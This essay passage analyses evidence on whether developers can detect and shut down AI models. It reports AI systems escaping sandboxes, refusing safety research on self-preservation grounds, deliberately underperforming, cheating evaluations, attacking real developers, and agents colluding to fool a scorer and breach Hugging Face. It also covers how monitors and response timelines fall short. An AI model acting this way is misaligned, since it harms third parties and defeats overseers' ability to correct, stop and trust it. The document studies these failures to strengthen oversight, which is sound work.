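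Anthropic gives no numbers for these grades. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak reason halves the risk, a moderate one cuts it to a fifth, and the reasons are independent. The chance of major harm would then be one in 100 for self-exfiltration and one in 40 for rogue deployment. The chance of a copy running beyond people's control, whether or not it caused major harm, would be one in 20 for self-exfiltration and one in eight for rogue deployment. A "very low" rating for harm can therefore go with much less confidence that the model could be shut down.

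### Where the reasons depend on each other

The reasons are not independent, because both halves of the argument rely on the judgment that Mythos Preview is not good at hiding its intentions. If it were, the monitors could miss an attempt, and the audits could have missed a hidden goal. In Anthropic's tests of covert ability, the model did somewhat better than earlier models but still rarely succeeded. Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging on those tests but thought it unlikely, partly because some of the scores had improved from model to model at a plausible rate. However, in one transcript from a separate evaluation, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse solution to look less suspicious.

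Some evidence suggests that audits and monitoring can at least back each other up. Anthropic has tested its audits on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. The audits succeeded in three exercises and failed in the fourth and most recent, but the company's monitoring caught the model that the audit had missed.

Anthropic also argued that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, which would give the monitors several chances. Its reasoning was statistical. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with the same probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and it is then

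(1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

which approaches 37% as n grows. Even a model that chose the best possible rate for attacking exactly once would therefore attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time.

But in most of the cases that make up the 63%, the model never attacks. If it attacks at least once, the chance that it attacks only once is about 58%. The calculation supports Anthropic's view that a single undetected attack is fairly unlikely overall, but it doesn't show that a model that attacks will do so again and give the monitors a second chance to catch it. It helps the monitors more that even one attempt at self-exfiltration would probably involve several highly suspicious actions.

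How much the security around the weights should count depends on what kind of attacker the model resembles. Anthropic designed that security to stop most attackers who do not work for a government. The company does not claim that it protects against sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Mythos Preview could not manage access permissions, but it worked inside the company and sometimes had fairly sensitive access, so an outside criminal is probably the wrong comparison.

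A safeguard may also not be running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, Anthropic did not notice that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover conversations with contractors. The filters had nothing to do with shutdown, but an argument that relies on safeguards assumes that they are switched on wherever the model is used.

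### The sandbox escape

The best-known episode from the testing of Mythos Preview seems to be direct evidence about shutdown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both, and the researcher found out from its email. Without being asked, the model also posted details of how it had escaped on several public but hard-to-find websites.

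The escape shows that the model was able to get out of that particular sandbox, which Anthropic had meant to be secure. It is hardly evidence that the model tends to escape, because the model was following an instruction. The posts are some evidence about its tendencies, because in making them the model went beyond its instructions in a way that could have helped other people attack Anthropic's systems. Anthropic interpreted the posts as an attempt to demonstrate success, which suggests that the model was overdoing a task more than avoiding control.

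The model did not defeat shutdown either. Its weights were on a separate, better protected system, and it showed no ability to reach them or any of Anthropic's internal services. Ending the program that ran the weights would have stopped the model but would not have removed the posts. It is less reassuring that the researcher learned of the escape from the model's own email, because a model trying to stay free would not have sent it.

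How far the result generalizes also depends on the sandbox. An outside tester found that Mythos Preview was very good at escaping from sandboxes that had known flaws or were misconfigured. Within the limits of that test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. A developer that configures its sandboxes correctly could therefore still hope to contain a similar model, but Anthropic acknowledged that its own sandboxes were sometimes misconfigured.

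### When a model passes every test

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models fell short of dangerous ability. A model that failed these tasks probably couldn't do the harder work that Anthropic was worried about. Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on almost all of the tasks. One task was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, and the model achieved almost 400-fold.

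The tests were then saturated, meaning that scores were too high to tell one strong model from another. A saturated test no longer provides any evidence that a model is not dangerous, though saturation does not show that the model is dangerous.

The tasks were about automating AI research, which Anthropic treats as a separate risk from misalignment. Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview could not replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. To keep making that claim, it turned to four other kinds of evidence.

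Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model, but this time it did not check.

Anthropic based the conclusion mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's view that the model was not close to replacing the company's staff. The officer formed this view by talking with staff and watching their work. Anthropic admitted that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this view, because the model does so well at anything precise enough to be a formal test.

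Anthropic adapted a general capability index from Epoch AI that uses hundreds of benchmarks to place about 300 models on a single scale. Ability rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the periods. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers, and said this was the part of its case it could least substantiate in public.

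METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release. In another outside test, the model rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, work that might take an experienced engineer up to a week. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two. The testers had little time, so Mythos Preview might have done better with more time.

These sources are better than nothing, and outside testing has the advantage that Anthropic doesn't control what the testers find. But they measure something broader and vaguer than the old tests did. None of them measures whether a model could copy its weights out or keep a hidden copy running, so they can't restore the argument that a model is unable to prevent its own shutdown. Staff are also likely to judge a model by how useful it is in their daily work, and a model with bad judgment about which project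 matters could still be very good at breaking into computers.

In July 2026, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic was still "going on vibes" and showed no sign of fixing the problem. In its August risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

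General measures of ability do allow a useful argument by comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, states that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and had no new worrying tendencies. Since Anthropic had rated Fable 5 as very low risk, it gave Opus 5 a similar rating. This saves a lot of work when the two models are close, but any mistake in the old rating carries over to the new one.

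### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic changed the old rating three weeks later.

| 2026 | Models covered | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | All models (first risk report) | Very low |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| July | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
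| August | All models (second risk report) | Low |
| September | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The September system card attributes the change to increased uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, the best known being the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic did not attribute the change to a worse result on any of its own tests. It found that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert abilities than earlier models, but decided this did not raise the risk above the level it had set in August.

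The change seems reasonable. Anthropic's argument depended heavily on what models tend to do in real work, and the incidents were new evidence about how capable agents behave when pursuing a goal. But the models it had rated in June and July had not changed by August. If "low" was the right rating in August, people who relied on the earlier ratings had more confidence than the evidence justified. More tests of the kind Anthropic was already running might not have revealed this.

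The results for Mythos 5.2 show that the risk rating only loosely follows any single test score. In November, Help Net Security reported on a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox to give the model a real opportunity to go outside it. Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Although Mythos 5.2 did this far less often than Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its risk as "low", which is higher than the "very low" rating it gave Mythos 5 in June.

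These ratings can be consistent. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and its users tend to trust it with more. Anthropic compares this to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would because the guide takes them up harder climbs. Anthropic's uncertainty had also grown since June. A big improvement in behaviour can therefore leave the rating no better, and readers can't tell from the rating alone which of these factors has changed.

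The fall to 3.1% is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from the model holding back because it suspected a test. Even if the rate holds in real use, a company that gave the model 1,000 tasks with similar opportunities should expect it to take about 31 of them. Using a stray password falls far short of copying weights, so the figure is better evidence of whether the model respects limits than of whether anyone could stop it.

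### What a verbal rating commits Anthropic to

The April report gives no probability for its "very low" rating, but it describes the kind of harm Anthropic had in mind, such as a model raising the chance of a later global catastrophe by half or more. It applies the rating both to the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers are already doing and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The report states no threshold of the kind Clymer and colleagues proposed for safety cases, so it is hard to say what would have shown the rating to be wrong.

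The change of rating also did not lead to an obvious change in what Anthropic does. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release one powerful internal model but was not slowing AI development in general. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public 18 days after raising the rating. In June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave the risk as "low" where the body had "very low". This was only an editing mistake, but readers could not have worked out the right word from the company's later decisions, because it went on to release models under both ratings.

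Anthropic has committed itself mainly to disclosure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, requires it to publish risk reports and to explain how a significantly more capable model changes them. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them for revealing a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The reports let outsiders see that the case against a rogue deployment rests mostly on reasons that Anthropic itself calls weak, and argue with each of those reasons.

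The April report also has a section on what could change its conclusions, but it names no result that would lead Anthropic to restrict a model. It says the findings may not apply even to a similar later model, because small changes in training can alter a model's tendencies, and that Anthropic would probably repeat the analysis for new training runs. Anthropic could make its ratings firmer by linking them to events it already monitors. For example, it could promise to suspend unsupervised internal use of any model that launched agents without permission checks more than a set number of times in a month. If Anthropic also published the count, outsiders could hold it to the rating.

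## The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests: cheating, awareness of testing and fast-changing ability

Anthropic's ratings depended heavily on how its models tend to behave, and the company did most of that testing itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several developers, often before release. In 2026 it looked for sabotage, counted attempts to cheat, and measured how well models break into company networks. None of these tests involved shutting a model down, but they show how much the later behaviour of a model, or its successor, can differ from a result recorded before release.

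### A search for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether coding agents would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. A model that did so could weaken people's ability to control AI long before anyone tried to stop it, for instance by planting bugs in the tools that monitor later models.

The team tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. A separate copy of Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user's messages and the output of every command. In each scenario, the tested model had to help monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model. The team varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether a user was present, and whether the AI model under study was the tested model itself. The tested model could always do the work badly, so that the model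 under study would change less than the researchers wanted.

An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People read some of those runs and judged each one they read to be a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The team therefore confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. But they had no real cases to check the grader against, so it was hard to tune, and nobody knows how much sabotage it would miss. Running the same scenarios on a model trained to sabotage research would have given some idea of this.

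Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. One reason they often gave was that a model's self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping, which bears directly on shutdown. Telling them that the research would change their own model made no overall difference to how often they refused. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because people can see it and give the work to someone else. It would still be a problem for a developer that depended on models for research into making models easier to shut down.

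AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of the study, warns that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success. Suppose one real situation in 1,000 gave a model that confidence. A test of 200 scenarios drawn at random from real situations would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. A company that gave the model a million tasks would expose it to about 1,000.

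### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested, usually makes the model look safer than it is, because the model then has a reason to behave well.

Souly and colleagues tried to reduce this awareness by copying the tools and message format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the test looked more like real work. To check whether this worked, they took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, ran the same tasks through their simulation, and asked models which record in each pair came from a test. The models did little better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

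The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable. Models often described these situations as unusually sensitive, and making the simulation more convincing can't remove a clue that comes from the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that this does limited harm if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. For shutdown, that would even be reassuring, since a model that complied because it treated every shutdown notice as a test would also comply with a real one, at least until it learned to distinguish real notices from tests.

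With reasoning switched on, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 17% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. By December, the figure for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 was 96%, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The tests were different, so the figures do not form a trend, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may then dismiss it. Even so, the Mythos model seemed to take the situation as real in very few runs.

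A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly weaken a clean result. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never interferes with its shutdown. If all 300 runs count, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of interference is about 1%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 12 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the bound rises to about 22%. Even this may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the April study, but the team could not read its reasoning.

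### Cheating in cyber tests

Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour, while cheating distorts tests of ability, usually by making a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, reports that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat.

In these tests, a model had to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limited which systems it could attack. AISI counted it as cheating when a model broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task to take a shortcut to the goal, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. No one had told the models to cheat. An automated monitor read the full record of each run and flagged the run if the model tried to cheat at any point. The monitor could miss cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

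Counting by run also makes the rate depend on how long the runs are. A model with a 1% chance of cheating at each action would cheat at least once in 63% of runs of 100 actions, but in only 10% of runs of ten. A developer therefore can't apply a rate from a short test to agents that work for days.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of a model's training strongly affect the rate. In one case, a model was given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible by misconfiguring it, and the model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from the open internet. The attempt failed but set off a security alert. A run like this can't measure the skill being tested, but like Beam's self-copying, it shows what a model may try when it has no permitted way to finish a task.

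Evaluators usually correct for cheating by having people read the transcripts. AISI does this for every ability result it publishes, and believes that no undetected cheating has raised those scores. Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their reasoning either, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

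Treating every cheated run as a failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that spends its time looking for a shortcut may never show whether it could have done the task properly. If such failures are used to argue that a model is unable to do something, some of them may come from runs in which the model never really tried the task.

### Attacks on real people

Some models went beyond cheating in tests AISI ran between 25 and 28 July. It tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated company networks. The agents had internet access, as a real attacker would, and the model developers' safety filters were off. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted by a real software developer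 who had nothing to do with the test. The developer refused it, and AISI found no harm as a result.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that is an average across seven models, not the rate for any one of them. AISI identified no unsanctioned actions by five of the models, so the rate for Mythos 5 was probably much higher. The runs were also not fully independent, because one Mythos 5 agent left information in public to help agents in other runs.

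AISI ended the runs within about an hour of a security alert. This shows that people could stop these agents, which were running on AISI's machines and had not copied themselves elsewhere. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, and was ready to resume most testing at the start of October with tighter limits on internet access. These limits make testing safer but may remove the kind of opportunity that revealed the problem.

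In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why Mythos 5 had done this. The model had stated, often for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files.

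The team replayed the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the developer was a real person. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every run, which shows that a model's answer to a question about its behaviour can be poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a task. When the team also added an instruction not to attack to the summary, the model continued in three of 25 runs. Because the instruction was in the model's own summary and did not come from a user, this result may not carry over to a stop command.

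### Why a newer model may look safer

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each tried to attack an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver the attack | Main stated reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
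| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might attack. OpenAI's two later models in the table did attack, although this doesn't prove that skill was the cause. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the better reason, that the attack was outside its task or would do harm.

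Even that result is hard to interpret, because Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or just better at recognising the test. A developer that compared only the 60% and 0.3% rates would conclude that Mythos 5.1 was about 200 times safer than Mythos 5.

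A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed that real people could get hurt, so its 32% figure may be too high. The team therefore left the model out of the main analysis of the replayed attack.

However, the team advises testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model thought it was in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 claimed that real people were simulated. OpenAI has found models making such claims in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real. A developer testing whether a model would accept shutdown should therefore treat resistance in a simulation as a warning, even if the model had worked out that nothing was at stake.

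### Sandbagging and poor elicitation

Sandbagging, or underperforming in a test on purpose, makes a model look less capable than it is. Poor elicitation has the same effect, and evaluators can't tell the two apart from a low score alone.

In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. In April, Souly and colleagues had looked for something similar in four older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and had not found it. They never meant that result to cover later models, and within months it would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra. The November report also supports the worry that a model asked to plan attacks on its developer's safeguards might hold back.

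METR and Anthropic checked for sandbagging by comparing a model's scores with those of earlier models. Testers can also train the model on the task to see whether its score jumps. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods of detecting sandbagging. It used an auditing game, in which investigators try to find a flaw that others have planted. As with planted flaws in red-team tests, a method that finds planted sandbagging may miss the kind that a model has learned by itself.

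A model can also score below its true ability because testers gave it too little time or computing power. AISI's estimates of how long a hacking task models can complete assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and models might do better with a larger budget. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had far less time to study models before release, while computing costs were soaring and abilities were becoming harder to measure. If testing time shrinks as models improve, the gap between their measured and actual abilities is likely to grow.

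### From no successes to nothing but successes

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, show how quickly a finding about a model's ability can go out of date. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The range has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, but its network is small and weakly defended.

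AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which was Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its designers put the network through a security review and planted no route into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault. The 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under the same conditions is therefore about 78%.

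Those conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Both probably made the range easier than a real network with the same defences, but the results don't show by how much. AISI could measure the effect of the error by repeating the runs without it. Measuring the effect of defenders would take a different test, with people or software trying to detect and remove the intruder.

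The developer's safeguards were also off, so the result is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the model. But testing without them was the right choice for an inability argument, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests doesn't reduce the model's skill.

The jump from no successes to nothing but successes probably exaggerates how suddenly the underlying skill improved. If a range has 32 steps and a model passes each one 90% of the time, with no second tries, it will finish about 3% of its runs. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. If a test counts only complete runs, scores can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply within one generation of models.

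A test with several levels of difficulty gives more warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. These results show what Zero Energy alone would not have shown, that GPT-5.6 Sol already had some of the relevant skill and that GPT-6 Astra still had clear limits.

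*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had already cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and in May Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models were ahead of earlier projections. A fourfold safety margin lasts 16 months at the slower rate and about nine at the faster one.

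Zero Energy matters for shutdown because it weakens one objection to Palisade's replication experiment, that its agents had broken into computers with deliberately planted flaws. The two Astra models found their own way into a better protected network. The test didn't require them to copy their weights out of the network or keep a copy running there, so it doesn't show that either model could escape from OpenAI. But developers can no longer assume that careful design will keep a model out of a network. They have to rely more on noticing the intrusion, and GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run would have given a security team a little over five hours to do so.

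## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: how long it took to notice and stop the agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took more than eight days to notice. Both companies published dated accounts of the incident, so although it wasn't planned as a shutdown test, it gives a rough measurement of how fast a developer can find and stop its own agents.

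### What the agents were doing

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It ran the evaluation in a sandbox and turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

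OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a hidden string of characters as proof of a successful attack. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the string without doing the task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. An AI classifier judged that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were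 mainly seeking this information and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for solutions.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to check how they got the string, so they could have submitted it and passed.

Nothing the agents did was an attempt to avoid being shut down, so the incident is much better evidence about the people and systems responsible for stopping agents than about agents that try to avoid shutdown.

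### The timeline

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report, and the times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to a shared software store in OpenAI's research systems |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
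| 5 July | After the store crashes, staff discover the administrator access and take the store offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face for the first time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
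| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation completely |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all workloads of the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the family |

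A shutdown can be slow because people don't notice the problem, because they don't decide to act, or because the stop itself takes time. The dates allow a separate estimate of each delay:

| Delay | Measured from | Measured to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First data taken from Hugging Face | Alert on 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Deciding | Alert on 19 July | First runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
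| Completing | First runs stopped | Model family reported shut down | About 4 days |
| Completing, including the missed checkpoint | First runs stopped | Last checkpoint stopped | About 10 days |

Even the shortest of these times is long given how fast the agents moved. They went from running code on one of Hugging Face's servers to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. At the pace of the Palisade run that took about 50 minutes per hop, an agent would have had time for about 240 hops in a row before the alert. OpenAI's agents were not copying themselves, so this only illustrates how much time a self-replicating model might have had.

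### Noticing

OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible about nine days after the intrusion began. News reports usually put the delay at a week, which is right if counted from when the intrusion ended. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

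Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model the agents ran on. The next day, having read the disclosure without recognising its own agents' attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

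The alert on 19 July was about agents breaking further into OpenAI's own systems, not about the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. While investigating, OpenAI found some of Hugging Face's credentials and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already done so, which was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI would probably have found out eventually without the alert, because one of its internal addresses had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, but it might have taken much longer.

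OpenAI had been about as slow the first time. The agents gained administrator access on 26 June, and staff discovered it nearly nine days later, on 5 July. Staff were investigating because the agents' traffic had crashed the software store. Agents that used the store less heavily might have kept their access for longer.

Hugging Face was faster, but not fast enough to prevent serious damage. Its later reconstruction, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained the company's data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

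Weekend timing may have slowed OpenAI's response, although OpenAI has not said so. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and all three of OpenAI's alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came on weekends. A developer that practises shutdowns only on weekdays would not find out whether it responds more slowly on weekends.

### Deciding

On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the first runs five and a half hours after an alert. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about an hour when its own agents misbehaved later that month. Between the alert and the first stop, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine underlying their environment. They started reading the secrets 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert, so a response within two hours would probably have prevented that theft. One agent finished its task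 three minutes before OpenAI began stopping the runs.

An alert on 27 June led staff to the right evaluation, and they worked out that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. They still advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI began the final stop 22 days later.

If the June alert counts as noticing, OpenAI noticed within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access and spent most of the delay deciding whether to stop them. The remedy would then be clearer rules about when to stop a run and who may order it, because better monitoring would only have given staff more detail about something they had already seen. If only the July alert counts, most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed, and better monitoring is the obvious remedy.

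There is good evidence that deciding whether to act was a large part of the problem. When OpenAI investigated the crash on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. On-call staff had known about the board for eight days, and another team had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

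Stopping the run in June still might not have prevented the attack in July. After the crash, OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, rebuilt the software store, erased the agents' messages and fixed the flaw they had used to become administrators. But within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and they soon found a new way to leave each other messages. OpenAI points out that the research model had been trained while an unintended message board and internet access were available. Erasing the messages could not remove what the model had learned from using such a board.

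The decision to restart was as important as the decision to stop. OpenAI treated the episode mainly as a security flaw in one piece of software and restarted once it had dealt with the flaw. To learn from the pause, it would also have had to ask why so many agents were looking for a way out.

### Completing the stop

OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but stopping the model family took longer because a developer may have many versions of a model in use at once for training, testing and internal research. On 23 July, staff reported that all the family's workloads were shut down. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, but it did not explain in its report what had still been running. The last checkpoint was found on 29 July.

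These later steps were precautions. The last checkpoint had little traffic, and OpenAI does not report that it did any harm. But for six days the company wrongly believed it had stopped the whole family. A model trying to avoid shutdown would need only one forgotten checkpoint, so a developer that claims it can shut a model down should be able to list every place the model is running.

Even then, OpenAI may not know everything the agents did. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) noted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that details of many other incidents involving OpenAI's agents had emerged in the previous two weeks.

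### What the agents left behind

Stopping an agent does not undo its work. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the software store that the agents had used for messages. One of the accounts still existed more than seven hours after the shutdown began.

Agents could also build on earlier agents' work. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents based on a different unreleased model found material that the agents behind the earlier break-ins had left in the software store, and used it to regain administrator access. No model had to keep running or copy itself, so this falls outside the definition of defeating shutdown. Still, OpenAI could have stopped every agent involved in the Hugging Face attack without ending the threat to its own systems.

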